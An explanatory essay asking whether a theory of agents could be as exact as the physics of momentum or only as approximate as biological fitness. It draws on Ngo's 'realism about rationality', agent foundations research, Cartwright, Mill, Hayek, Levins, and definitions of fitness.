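# Can agency be modelled as precisely as physical laws, or only as approximately as biological fitness?

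## The dispute and the terms it uses

An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can describe as choosing actions in pursuit of goals, based on what it takes to be true. People are the standard example, and most writers also count animals and some computer programs. Agency is the property of being an agent, possibly to a degree. Economics, psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) all rely on theories of how agents behave, but researchers disagree about how exact such a theory could become. In the recent debate, the question is whether a mature theory of agents would resemble the physics of momentum or the biology of fitness. Momentum, the mass of a body times its velocity, obeys short and exact equations. Biological fitness is, roughly, the number of offspring an organism can be expected to leave in a given environment. Biologists need the concept, but they have no equation for calculating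 an organism's fitness from its traits.

If a woman wants to get home and knows that the last train leaves at 11:40 p.m., a friend who knows both facts can predict with good confidence that she will catch it, but not which carriage she will enter. He may only lack information, in which case learning that she likes a quiet seat and that the exit at her home station is at the rear would lead him to the rear carriage by the same reasoning, and a full theory of agents would take that reasoning further. Or the carriage may depend on so much about her and that particular evening that predicting it would require a description of the whole scene. The dispute is over what kind of knowledge the friend has and how precise anyone could make it.

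His reasoning uses most of the terms in the dispute. A goal is an outcome that an agent's actions tend to bring about even when circumstances change. For example, if one road to the station is closed, she takes another. A belief is whatever the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. If she had misread the timetable, a friend who knew of the mistake would predict that she would miss the train. A model is a simplified description of a system that someone can use to work out what the system will do, and a prediction is a claim about an observation that the predictor has not yet made. A law is a more general statement, usually an equation, that holds for every system of a certain kind. The friend has a model of one woman, but it is much less clear that any laws hold for all agents.

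The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts on them rationally. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, points out that the stance assumes rationality but leaves the theory of rationality open. Definitions of rationality often rely on the word "best". *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023), for instance, defines a rational agent as one that chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories and goals. This leaves open whether anyone can specify the best actions in a general and usable way, and whether real agents take them.

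### Ngo's essay of 2018

In a September 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named one side of the dispute "realism about rationality". He modelled the phrase on moral realism, the view that moral claims can be true whatever anyone thinks of them. He wrote that people ascribe properties to things to describe and predict them, and gave momentum, evolutionary fitness and intelligence as three useful examples. Physicists can write precise equations for momentum and prove things about it, but no biologist can take an organism and write a simple equation for its fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought this was because fitness depends on so much that a formula for it would have to describe the organism's entire body, behaviour, genes and environment, not because biologists had so far failed to find the equation.

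Rationality realism, in his definition, is the mindset on which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness. He listed nine ideas that the mindset makes seem natural. Four of them show its range:

- There is a simple yet powerful theoretical framework that describes intelligence in general.
- There is an "ideal" decision theory, a decision theory being a rule for choosing among options in the light of one's beliefs and preferences.
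- Given certain evidence, there is an objectively correct degree of confidence to have in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.
- Contradictory beliefs or preferences are really bad, even where nobody can see how they would lead to bad consequences.

Ngo excluded brute-force schemes from the first of these. His example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. He excluded it for the same reason that he would not call physics a simple yet powerful description of biology. The equations of physics can describe every animal in principle and still be useless to a zoologist, so the theory has to be simple at the level where people would apply it.

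A conversation about morality prompted the essay. Ngo told a friend that he could live with some contradictions among his moral preferences. The friend answered that such contradictions would break Ngo's thinking if someone scaled him up into a far more intelligent being. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be an assemblage of parts, as people are, so describing its "beliefs" would leave out a great deal, and that there might be no single correct way to scale him up. The essay applies this disagreement to models like the friend's model of the woman on her way to the station, which treat people as consistent agents with beliefs and goals. Such models work well in daily life. Extending them to much more intelligent agents might be like using Newton's physics where relativity is strictly correct, which gives good answers except in extreme cases, or like reasoning about outer space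 with a caveman's physical intuitions.

Ngo wrote that he mainly meant to explain his position, not to justify it, and he described the essay as an attempt to gesture at vague intuitions. He did not claim that all nine ideas were false. Based on the historical record, he was optimistic about using mathematics to describe things in general, but he expected it to do worse than that record on intelligence, and he thought rationality realists expected it to do better. The essay therefore explains the disagreement well but gives rather weak evidence about who is right.

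### Why the answer seemed to matter

Much of the interest came from a research programme called agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents, including how they should make decisions and how they should reason with limited computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, did much of this work in the hope of making advanced AI safe.

A typical problem is logical uncertainty. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to every theorem that follows from them, but nobody has worked out all the theorems. Ordinary probability theory still requires full confidence in every consequence of whatever one is certain of. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of such problems, notes that no computer program can produce probabilities consistent with all the consequences of sound theories. So no physical reasoner can meet the standard,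 yet human mathematicians guess quite sensibly about unproved statements. Researchers in agent foundations want to know what makes such guesses good.

Their methods are unusual for a study of something in the world. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes his work as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon almost exclusively through mathematics, and he finds it hard to think of an experiment that would help. He thinks researchers lack understanding of information they already have. He compares his work to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing developed in 1936. As far as Altair can tell, Turing settled none of its problems by experiment. An anonymous reader replied that computation may be a rare exception among the intuitive notions people have tried to formalise. The reader added that humans fit the description of an agent well in some respects and badly in others,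 and that finding out which is which takes data.

Whether agency is more like momentum or fitness matters directly to this programme. If agency has an exact and simple theory, mathematicians might find it before anyone builds very powerful AI, and engineers might use it to design systems whose behaviour they can guarantee. If it does not, theorists who work apart from experiment could spend years proving results about objects that resemble no real system. Ngo said his doubts about agent foundations were closely tied to his doubts about rationality realism. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, separates the worry that no such theory exists from the worry that one could exist but be of little help to people who build AI by machine learning.

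### Who holds what

In 2018 Ngo doubted that intelligence has a simple theory, though he has since come close to the view he criticised. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, expected a theory of bounded rationality (good reasoning under limits of time and computing power) to be about as mathematically neat as electromagnetism. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, thought that theories of agency would be roughly as precise as the theory of fitness, and that the case for studying them depended little on whether they could match the precision of physics. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, said that a relatively simple abstract theory of intelligence should exist, however messy brains may be. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, guessed that no theory of rationality would be precise enough for others to build many layers of further work on it.

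These positions are harder to compare than they look, because Demski and Filan meant different things by "like fitness". Demski had in mind population genetics, which is full of equations but relies on unrealistic assumptions such as perfectly separate generations and perfectly random mating. Filan had imagined something far looser, about as precise as theories of liberalism or explanations of why England industrialised first. When Filan explained this, Demski agreed that such looseness would make a large difference to what research is worth doing, but he denied that agency is so intractable. He suggested that a better contrast with momentum would have been the bystander effect, the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to help someone when others are present. Some of the dispute was therefore verbal. The wiki page's title includes the words "something like" to acknowledge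 that the participants also disagree about what the dispute is.

By 2020 Ngo had revised his own distinction. He now separated the question of how lawlike the best description of working intelligence will turn out to be from the question of how well defined intelligence is in the limit, where people speak of "perfect rationality". He used "realism about rationality" only for a view about the limit. Fitness was again the example. It is a sound concept for actual organisms, but Ngo doubted that "perfect fitness" means anything. Someone can therefore expect good laws of ordinary agents and still think the idea of a perfectly rational agent is incoherent.

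### Older and newer versions of the question

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) had already briefly discussed how lawlike intelligence is. Ngo had not seen the paper when he wrote his essay. They call intelligence intelligible to the degree that efficient algorithms for it can be derived from a few simple principles, like those of physics. The less intelligible it is, the more those algorithms have to be a patchwork of solutions to special cases. At the intelligible end they place John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who joked that human-level AI might need 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. At the other end they place the view that the human mind is a collection of separate adaptations, like a Swiss army knife.

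Their evidence comes partly from mathematics. With infinite computing power, a learning algorithm written in under 100 lines of code can eventually predict any data source as well as any computable predictor. This shows that general prediction has some simple structure, but it leaves open whether any efficient algorithm is both general and simple. The "no free lunch" theorems show that a learner with finite data must make guesses that are right in some possible worlds and wrong in others, so general intelligence can exist only if the world contains regularities that many different tasks share.

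The rest of their evidence comes from animals. If intelligence follows from simple principles, evolution should be able to produce a more intelligent animal by adding more of the same brain structures. If it is a bag of tricks, no simple mutation should help, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book produces the numbers in the second half. Brain size does correlate with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, and complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. On the other hand, people do well at ancestral tasks such as seeing and navigating but badly at long mental arithmetic, which suggests specialised abilities being put to new uses. Salamon and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakly favours intelligibility, but call it extremely preliminary.

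Even that modest conclusion concerns only how compact a recipe for intelligence could be. A compact recipe would not necessarily let anyone calculate what an intelligent system will do. Large neural networks, which came later, show how large this gap can be. Engineers improve them largely by adding more of the same components, which counts in favour of intelligibility by the test for brains. Yet the resulting systems are black boxes, which the 2010 paper associates with a lack of intelligibility. A recent statement of the optimistic view, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, accepts this tension. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, a website accompanying a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, and compares the present state of the field to alchemy while maintaining that intelligence is intelligible in principle.

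A newer version of the question asks whether there is one thing for a theory to describe. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, define intelligence realism as the view that intelligence is a single, universal capacity which scientists can discover and by which they can rank different systems. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each bound to its setting, with no common scale. For a realist formula the paper turns to a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

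Υ(π) = Σ w<sub>μ</sub> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is how well the agent does in that environment, and w<sub>μ</sub> is the environment's weight; the sum runs over all environments. The formula is exact, but it ranks agents only after someone has chosen the weights. Pluralists deny that such different environments belong in one sum. They point to desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This method suits a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) similarly expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others.

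Oldenburg and colleagues note that pluralists accept formal models of ant navigation and of human planning, and deny only that one framework unifies them. There could therefore be many exact theories of particular kinds of agent but no exact theory of agents in general, a possibility that the contrast between momentum and fitness obscures. Oldenburg and colleagues also observe that "real" and "single" are separable claims, but treat them together because AI researchers tend to hold both.

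The word "realism" also makes it easy to confuse whether agents are real with whether anyone can model them exactly. Demski made the clearest objection to the word, pointing out that tables and chairs are real but have no precise mathematical theory. Conversely, a frictionless plane has exact mathematics but does not exist. Doubt about one question therefore does not settle the other.

Demski also distinguished two meanings of "model agency exactly". It can mean understanding agents well enough to build one from any materials, even pasta and rubber bands, an image he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Demski believed that people would reach that level of understanding. The phrase can also mean predicting what an agent will do before anyone runs it. He expected such predictions to be only approximate, because the designer of a learning system cannot be sure exactly what it will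 learn from a complex problem.

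## What precision means, and how much of it physics has

Whether a theory of agents could be as precise as physics depends on what "precise" means, and people in the debate have used the word in at least four senses. A concept can be precise because it has an exact definition, so that two competent people never disagree about how it applies. A theory can be precise because its consequences follow by proof, without anyone having to use judgement. It can also be precise because its predictions about real systems are accurate, or because it has wide scope, with one set of statements covering many different systems.

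A theory often has one of these qualities without the others. Chess players can define perfect play exactly, and mathematicians have proved that from the opening position either one side can force a win or both can force a draw. Nobody knows which, and the proof doesn't help anyone predict what two ordinary players will do next. Centuries before Newton explained the tides, harbour pilots could tell from the age of the moon roughly when the water at their own quay would be high, but their rule was useless at another port along the coast. The rule that prices rise when goods run short applies to nearly every market in history, but nobody can use it alone to work out a single price.

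Momentum became the standard of comparison because physicists have all four together, at least in favourable conditions. (Some participants also ask that others be able to build further layers of theory on a precise one, which depends largely on its accuracy.)

### Two carts and an electron

Suppose a 2 kg cart rolls at 3 m/s into a 1 kg cart at rest, and the two stick together. Their total momentum is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 kg m/s before the collision and the same after it. The joined carts have a mass of 3 kg, so 3v = 6 and they move at v = 2 m/s.

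This answer comes from the law of conservation of momentum, under which the total momentum of a set of bodies stays the same unless a net outside force acts on them. The definition of momentum as mass times velocity could not give the answer by itself, because it only names a product and no observation could contradict it. To make the prediction, someone must know both masses and the first cart's speed. For the prediction to be correct, the carts must stick together and no net outside force may act on them. If friction drags on the pair with a force of 0.3 newtons for one second, they lose 0.3 kg m/s of momentum and slow to 1.9 m/s.

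The carts end up moving at 2 m/s whether they join by magnets, hooks or wet clay. Their kinetic energy falls from 9 joules to 6, and the missing 3 joules go into heat, noise and bent metal in proportions that would be hopeless to calculate. Nobody needs those proportions to find the speed. Conservation of momentum is useful largely because it lets people leave out nearly everything, and Ngo thought no formula for fitness could do that.

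It also leaves some questions open. If the carts bounce apart, conservation gives only one equation, 2v₁ + v₂ = 6, for two unknown speeds. Perfectly springy carts would leave at 1 and 4 m/s, and less springy ones at speeds closer together, so predicting the speeds also requires examining the carts.

The most accurate predictions in physics concern much smaller things. An electron behaves like a tiny magnet, and physicists express its strength as a pure number, g/2. In *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*, Fan, Myers and colleagues (2022) held a single electron in a trap at a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero and compared how fast its spin turns in a magnetic field with how fast it circles. They measured g/2 as 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits, or about 1.3 parts in ten trillion.

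The prediction starts from an equation by Paul Dirac, which gives exactly 1. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged matter interact, then supplies a series of ever smaller corrections:

g/2 = 1 + C₂(α/π) + C₄(α/π)² + C₆(α/π)³ + …

Here α is the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. Other forces add tiny terms. The first coefficient, C₂, is exactly 1/2, and its term alone gives a prediction of 1.00116141, which is correct to about two parts in a million. The later coefficients are far harder to calculate. Gabrielse and Venanzoni (2025), in *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments*, report that the fifth involves 12,672 diagrams, each of which stands for an integral to be evaluated.

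Theory and measurement agree to about one part in a trillion. Uncertainty in α, which physicists have to measure, currently limits the prediction more than the calculation does. A better value could make the test ten times more precise. The two best measurements, one on caesium atoms in 2018 and one on rubidium in 2020, differ by more than five standard deviations, so they give two different predictions. The *Technical Proposal for the Atom Interferometer CERN Experiment (AICE) Facility* (2026) still treats the conflict as unexplained.

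A second record comes from hydrogen. Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen*, measured the frequency of light that lifts the atom from one energy level to another. They found 730,690,248,610.79 kHz, with an uncertainty of 0.48 kHz. The theory predicts the same value, with an uncertainty of 0.23 kHz. With uncertainties of that size, the match in the final digits is luck, but the comparison still tests the theory to 0.7 parts in a trillion. This prediction also needed an outside input, the radius of the proton. Earlier measurements on ordinary hydrogen had given radii that partly disagreed, and nobody could test the theory at this level until that disagreement was resolved.

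### Where exact laws predict badly

The planets obey the same laws of motion as the carts, with corrections from Einstein, and astronomers can ignore almost everything about them except their masses, positions and velocities. Few problems in physics have a better model. Even so, nobody can say where the Earth will be in its orbit 100 million years from now. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, explains that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years, and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. The motion is chaotic, which means that small differences in the starting point grow exponentially. In this case they grow roughly tenfold every 10 million years:

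error after t years ≈ error today × 10<sup>t / 10,000,000</sup>

Better measurement therefore extends predictions only a little. An astronomer who located the Earth a thousand times more accurately, to 15 millimetres, could predict its position only 30 million years further ahead. Predicting its position to within 150 metres after 500 million years would require knowing its position today to about 10<sup>−42</sup> metres, according to *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (Batygin and Laughlin, 2008). For comparison, a proton is roughly 10<sup>−15</sup> metres across.

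Beyond that horizon, astronomers work with odds. Laskar and a colleague computed 2,501 versions of the next five billion years, each from a starting point that fits the observations equally well. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit stretched so far that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun. These odds depend on what the model includes. Leaving out general relativity raises the figure to about 60%. In *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, Kaib and Raymond (2025) included the stars that will pass near the Sun, which most earlier simulations had left out, and found that they raise the odds of Mercury's orbit becoming unstable by 50 to 80%.

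The equations are still exact. Physicists keep the definitions, the proofs and the scope, and lose only the accuracy of their predictions, and they can calculate when that will happen. Since the solar system has an exact theory but is unpredictable in the long term, being unable to predict what an agent will do in ten years' time is not by itself evidence that agents lack an exact theory.

Nobody can predict the path of a banknote in the wind for more than a few seconds. In 1933 Otto Neurath, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, imagined the wind sweeping a thousand-dollar bill across St Stephen's Square in Vienna, and asked where it would land. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who later emphasised the example, calls such cases "refugee facts". She asks whether physicists could always bring them under their fundamental laws with enough effort, or whether some facts must stand on their own.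 As Peter Lipton puts it, she suggests that the world may be "dappled", with laws that might govern the planets but not the fluttering bill.

### Cartwright's argument and the replies to it

That suggestion grew out of an argument in Cartwright's *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), where she held that fundamental laws describe highly idealised objects in models, not reality. Her main example is Newton's law of gravity, according to which two bodies attract each other with a force of Gmm′/r², where m and m′ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. An electron and a proton attract each other in this way, but their electrical attraction is about 10<sup>39</sup> times as strong, so the force between them is nowhere near Gmm′/r². If the law describes the force between any two bodies, it is false, and Cartwright insists that it is not even approximately true. Adding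 "provided that no other force acts" would make it true, but very few bodies meet that condition, so the law would explain very little. In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, one of the book's essays, she describes this as a trade-off between truth and explanatory power.

The natural reply is that the law gives only gravity's contribution to the force, and that contributions add up. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill similarly held that each mechanical cause has its full effect even when several act together. Cartwright answered that only the total force is real, and that people do the adding, on paper. That may be right, but the adding gives correct totals for many combinations of bodies that nobody had tried before, which would be strange if the laws were simply false.

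Others object to Cartwright's picture of physics as a whole. Earman, Roberts and Smith doubt that any law of physics has an "other things being equal" clause that nobody could remove. If physicists could spell out the exceptions but don't bother, the clause reflects only laziness. Carl Hoefer thinks the history and present state of physics give strong and varied evidence that universal laws exist. In a later *Reply* to her critics, Cartwright granted that she sometimes overstates her case, and she regards the question as open.

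The electron experiment offers some support to each side. Fan and colleagues had to isolate the electron from almost every other influence, as Cartwright would expect. The walls of their trap still disturbed it slightly, but they used the same physics to calculate the disturbance and correct for it. After the correction, their results at eleven different magnetic fields agreed. This looks like a law that still holds when other laws are also at work. They could not fully explain why one of the two signals was broader than theory predicts, though they suspect that small vibrations were shaking the magnet.

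Cartwright's opponents can accept the part of her argument that bears on agents, so most of the dispute doesn't need to be settled here. Physicists get their most accurate predictions by shielding a system from its surroundings or by calculating how the surroundings affect it. Neither is easy with an agent. Goals are visible mainly when circumstances change, so an agent shielded from all change would show very little of what a theory of agency is about.

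Kosoy also objected to treating momentum as the model of exactness, because in some curved spacetimes it has no exact definition. Adding up the momenta of distant bodies requires comparing directions at different places, which is easy on a flat sheet. But if someone carries an arrow across a curved surface, keeping it as straight as possible, its final direction can depend on the route. General relativity has the same problem, and in a spacetime that curves irregularly there may be no agreed total momentum to conserve. For carts on a track, the curvature is far too slight to notice. Still, even momentum, the debate's own example, is exact only within a domain, so it would be unreasonable to expect a theory of agents to be exact everywhere.

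### Order from disorderly parts

People who doubt that agents have exact laws often point out that brains are messy. Gases show that this is too quick. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, which collide billions of times a second, and nobody could follow even a few of them for long. But anyone who slowly squeezes the air into half the space, at the same temperature, will find that its pressure doubles, very nearly. The law is

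PV = NkT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. Strictly, it holds for an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no room and do not attract each other, but air at ordinary pressure comes close.

The regularity comes from averaging. Pressure is the momentum that molecules deliver to each unit area of wall every second, summed over an enormous number of small, nearly independent collisions. The relative size of the random variation in such a sum shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of collisions. It is around 10% for a hundred collisions, and less than one part in a hundred billion for as many collisions as there are molecules in the litre.

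The important word is "independent". Suppose each of N people is unpredictable by an amount σ (the standard deviation), and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, because they read the same news or copy each other. The variance of their average is then

σ² × [1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N)]

For 10,000 people with no correlation between them, the average typically differs from its expected value by 1% of σ. With a correlation of only 0.01, it differs by about 10%, and adding more people hardly reduces this. So laws about crowds may be good when the members act separately and much worse when they watch each other. It is less clear whether a single agent can have good laws, because the parts of a brain or a computer program affect one another in organised ways, and what the agent does depends on that organisation, which averaging would discard. An exact theory of the whole is still possible even if the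 parts are messy, but the gas laws give no particular reason to expect one for agents.

### Tides, patterns and trade-offs

Long before the debate of 2018, several writers had tried to describe knowledge that is less precise than our knowledge of momentum but better than mere opinion. In Book VI of *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill asked whether there could be a science of human nature, and compared it with the science of tides. The main causes of tides are the pull of the moon and the sun, and people can calculate their effects. But the height of the water on a given day also depends on the wind and the shape of the sea bed, which are hard to know or to calculate with. General predictions about tides are therefore correct, but particular ones are only approximate. Mill thought the study of human nature could be a science of this kind, though it fell far short of the astronomy of his time.

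He also remarked that astronomy had once been no better. Laskar describes one way it improved. Observers had found that Jupiter seemed to be speeding up and Saturn slowing down, and Edmond Halley corrected his tables for the drift without a theory to explain it. In the 1780s Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that the drift followed from gravity alone and would reverse over about nine centuries. His formulas matched a Babylonian observation of Jupiter, made in 240 BC, to within 5 seconds of arc.

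Mill did not expect the same success with individual people. He argued that even if we knew the laws of character perfectly, we would never have all the facts about a person's circumstances. He was more hopeful about large groups, because a statement that is only probable about one person can be practically certain about the group as a whole. This is the same argument as the one for gases, and it also requires the individuals to be independent of one another.

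The comparison with tides assumes, though Mill could not check it, that a few large causes account for most of what people do and many small ones for the rest. In the case of the woman and the last train, her wish to get home and the timetable would correspond to the moon, and whatever settles her choice of carriage would be more like the wind. If agents generally work that way, predictions should improve steadily as people add local facts, as they did with tides. From the 1860s, William Thomson and others took the rhythms from astronomy and measured how strongly each one showed up at a particular harbour, which produced tables good enough for ships to rely on. But if hundreds of causes of similar size settle what a person does, predictions have no dominant cause to start from.

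Friedrich Hayek, an economist, gave a different account in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964). He argued that some patterns appear only when many elements interact, and that no one can find out the state of all those elements. A theory of such a pattern lets people predict what kind of event will happen, but not which particular event. He called this pattern prediction, and his main example was evolution by natural selection. Biologists cannot use the theory of evolution to predict which species will exist in a million years, but the theory would be refuted if horses suddenly gave birth to foals with wings, or if cutting the same paw off dogs for many generations led to puppies born without it. Similarly, economists have equations that describe how all the prices in a market depend on one another, but nobody could ever collect the numbers needed to solve them.

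Hayek distinguished this from statistics, which copes with large numbers by treating the elements as if they had no systematic connection to each other. In the cases he was dealing with, those connections are essential, as they are inside an agent. "Pattern prediction" could easily become an excuse for vague theories. Hayek accepted that theories of complex things rule out less than theories of simple ones, but thought scientists should pursue them anyway. The examples of the horses and dogs suggest a fair test, which is to ask in advance what observation would count against the pattern. Biologists can often make much more precise predictions than those, but Hayek thought evolution would be a respectable theory even if they could not.

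The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that models of plant and animal populations cannot maximise generality, realism and precision all at once. A model that included everything might need a hundred equations and more measurements than anyone could make in a lifetime, and its answers would mean nothing to the modeller. So modellers give up some of one to get more of the others. Fishery scientists made realistic models with precise outputs for a few kinds of fish. Others wrote general and precise equations for predators and prey that ignored most of what the animals do. Levins preferred general and realistic models that predict only whether a quantity will rise or fall. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that modellers can guard against error by building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they share.

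Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised this in 1993. They took a model to be more general if it applies to more real systems, more realistic if it includes more of the factors that matter, and more precise if it makes sharper predictions, whether or not those come true. They found no necessary conflict between these three properties. For example, if a modeller adds a disease term to an equation for population growth, and lets the term be zero where there is no disease, the new equation is more general and more realistic than the old one, and its predictions are just as sharp once the values are filled in. They also objected to trusting a result because several models share it. If every model is false, it is unclear why their agreement should be evidence of anything, and they may all contain the same mistake.

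Levins replied that Orzack and Sober had analysed finished formulas, whereas he had been writing about what scientists do with limited time and data, and with an understanding that changes as they work. Their argument seems right as logic, and the history of momentum supports it, since physicists did get a theory that is general, realistic and precise. But a disease term that is easy to add to a formula may take years of fieldwork to measure. Anyone who models agents will have to do that kind of work for each new kind of agent, unless they find a quantity that, like momentum, lets them leave out most of the details.

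### Building an agent and predicting one

Demski's two meanings of "model agency exactly" differ in difficulty. Building an agent from full understanding takes only one design that the builder understands, and the builder can choose it for its clarity. Predicting agents in general takes a theory that works on any agent, however it came about. Physicists have mostly earned their reputation for precision on tasks of the first, easier kind. Fan and colleagues, for example, built surroundings in which an electron is easy to predict, rather than trying to predict one in a thundercloud. An engineer who designs an agent from scratch has the same freedom to make it easy to predict, but an engineer who receives a large neural network trained by somebody else does not.

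Even a builder with a perfect plan may be unable to predict what the finished system will do. A double pendulum, one rod hung from the end of another, is easy to build and has exact equations of motion, but its large swings are chaotic. As Demski noted, the designer of a learning program also cannot be sure what it will learn.

At least one participant in the debate was nevertheless working mainly towards the harder goal, a theory that would let its user analyse any agent, including one made by machine learning. Kosoy hopes for something in between. She compares the theory she wants to computational complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems require. One simple result in that field concerns sorting five cards, which can be in 120 different orders. Each comparison of two cards has two possible results, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 orders. Any method that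 always sorts five cards by comparing them in pairs must therefore sometimes need at least seven comparisons. The proof covers every such method, including those nobody has invented, but it can't be used to predict which two cards a particular method will compare first.

Such results have exact definitions and proofs and apply very widely, and they predict patterns in Hayek's sense. Demski also hoped for a theory of arbitrary agents that would predict them only in broad strokes.

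## Fitness and what evolutionary theory predicts

Ngo used fitness as an example of a useful property with no simple equation, but biologists use fitness in many equations. Population geneticists put fitness values into formulas, prove theorems about the results and sometimes make correct forecasts. They usually measure or assume those values and rarely derive them from an organism's anatomy and habits. The claim that agency is "like fitness" is therefore more or less discouraging depending on which part of biology the speaker has in mind.

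### Counting offspring and expecting them

The simplest definition makes an organism's fitness the number of offspring it actually leaves. This is easy to apply, but it undermines the theory's best-known slogan. If "the fittest" means "those that leave the most offspring", then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true whatever happens and explains nothing. Opponents of Darwin have long made this complaint, and biologists have often defined fitness in ways that invite it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* cites the biologist C. H. Waddington, who in 1968 called the fittest individuals those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

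Counting offspring also gives odd results. Suppose lightning kills one of two squirrels before it breeds, while the other raises six young. By this count, the survivor was far fitter, even though the two had exactly the same traits and lived in the same wood.

Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed that fitness is a propensity, a tendency that may or may not show itself. A glass can be fragile and never break, and an organism can be disposed to leave several offspring and leave none. The usual measure of this propensity multiplies each possible number of offspring by its probability and adds the results, so an animal with an even chance of leaving none or four has an expected number of two. On this view the squirrels are equally fit, and the slogan could turn out false, because the fitter type will probably increase but may not.

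Philosophers disagree about what these probabilities are. Brandon and a colleague suggested in 1996 that some might be irreducible, like those of quantum mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no independent evidence that quantum events contribute significantly to most fitness differences, and says the probabilities may only express ignorance of causes. In that case, someone who knew enough about the wood and the weather could have predicted the lightning, and the number of offspring they expected each squirrel to have would match the actual number.

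Variation causes a more practical problem. In an example of Brandon's, organisms of type A leave two offspring every year, while those of type B leave one in odd years and three in even years. If parents die after breeding, both types average two per year. But after ten years a single A has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 descendants, and a single B has (1 × 3)<sup>5</sup> = 243. (The encyclopedia prints 512 for A, which is one doubling short.) Growth multiplies from year to year, so the average that matters is the geometric mean. For B this is √(1 × 3), or about 1.73. A common approximation subtracts a penalty for variance:

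long-run growth ≈ mean − variance / (2 × mean)

For B that gives 2 − 1/4 = 1.75.

In the 1970s the geneticist John Gillespie showed that variation in offspring number among individuals within one generation also affects fitness. If each individual's luck is independent of the others', the fitness of a type is roughly μ − σ²/N, where μ is the mean number of offspring, σ² is the variance and N is the population size. A variance of 1 lowers fitness by a tenth of an offspring in a population of ten, but by only a millionth in a population of a million. So two organisms with identical traits and surroundings can differ in fitness because their populations differ in size.

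Brandon responded with a definition that leaves a gap to be filled in for each case:

fitness = expected offspring − f(E, σ²)

Here E is the environment, and f is some function of the variance that a biologist can specify only after studying the particular organisms. Even this is too simple, because selection sometimes favours more variance where average fitness is low, and a lopsided distribution of offspring can matter apart from its variance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the list of such factors is probably endless, because every successful way of reproducing provokes counter-strategies in competitors.

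Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey tried to close the gap in 2013 by defining fitness as long-run growth. In simplified notation,

F = exp( lim<sub>t→∞</sub> (1/t) × E[ln φ(t)] )

where φ(t) is the number of descendants at time t and E stands for the expected value. For type B this gives √3 without any added penalty. But F is zero if every possible line of descendants eventually dies out, and it may have no value at all if the numbers swing too wildly. Pence and Ramsey state conditions under which F is well defined. Even where they hold, a biologist who wanted to know F for a zebra would need probabilities for everything that might happen to its descendants for ever. Fitness can thus have an exact definition and still be out of reach of calculation.

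### From traits to fitness

All these definitions refer to descendants. A definition based on traits would be more useful for prediction, because someone could work out an organism's prospects by examining it. Under the definition Dennett offered in 1995, one organism is fitter than another if its traits more fully solve the "design problems" set by the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can count these problems or measure how much better one organism solves them. An antelope has to find water, resist parasites, attract mates and outrun lions, and biologists have no general rule for weighing a little more speed against a little less resistance to parasites. Weighting each problem by its effect on the number of descendants would make the definition circular. Biologists have mostly given up on definitions like this and rely on reproductive rates.

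In *The Supervenience of Biological Concepts* (1978), Alexander Rosenberg described fitness as "supervening" on an organism's physical, behavioural and ecological properties, which means that two organisms cannot differ in fitness unless they differ in some of those properties. But organisms that differ in almost every way can be equally fit. In a 1994 book, Rosenberg concluded from this that life is too complicated for biologists ever to find any laws except the theory of natural selection itself. He reasoned that natural selection favours whatever does a job, however it is done. Prey animals, for example, escape by running, burrowing, tasting foul or looking like twigs, and each method has many physical forms.

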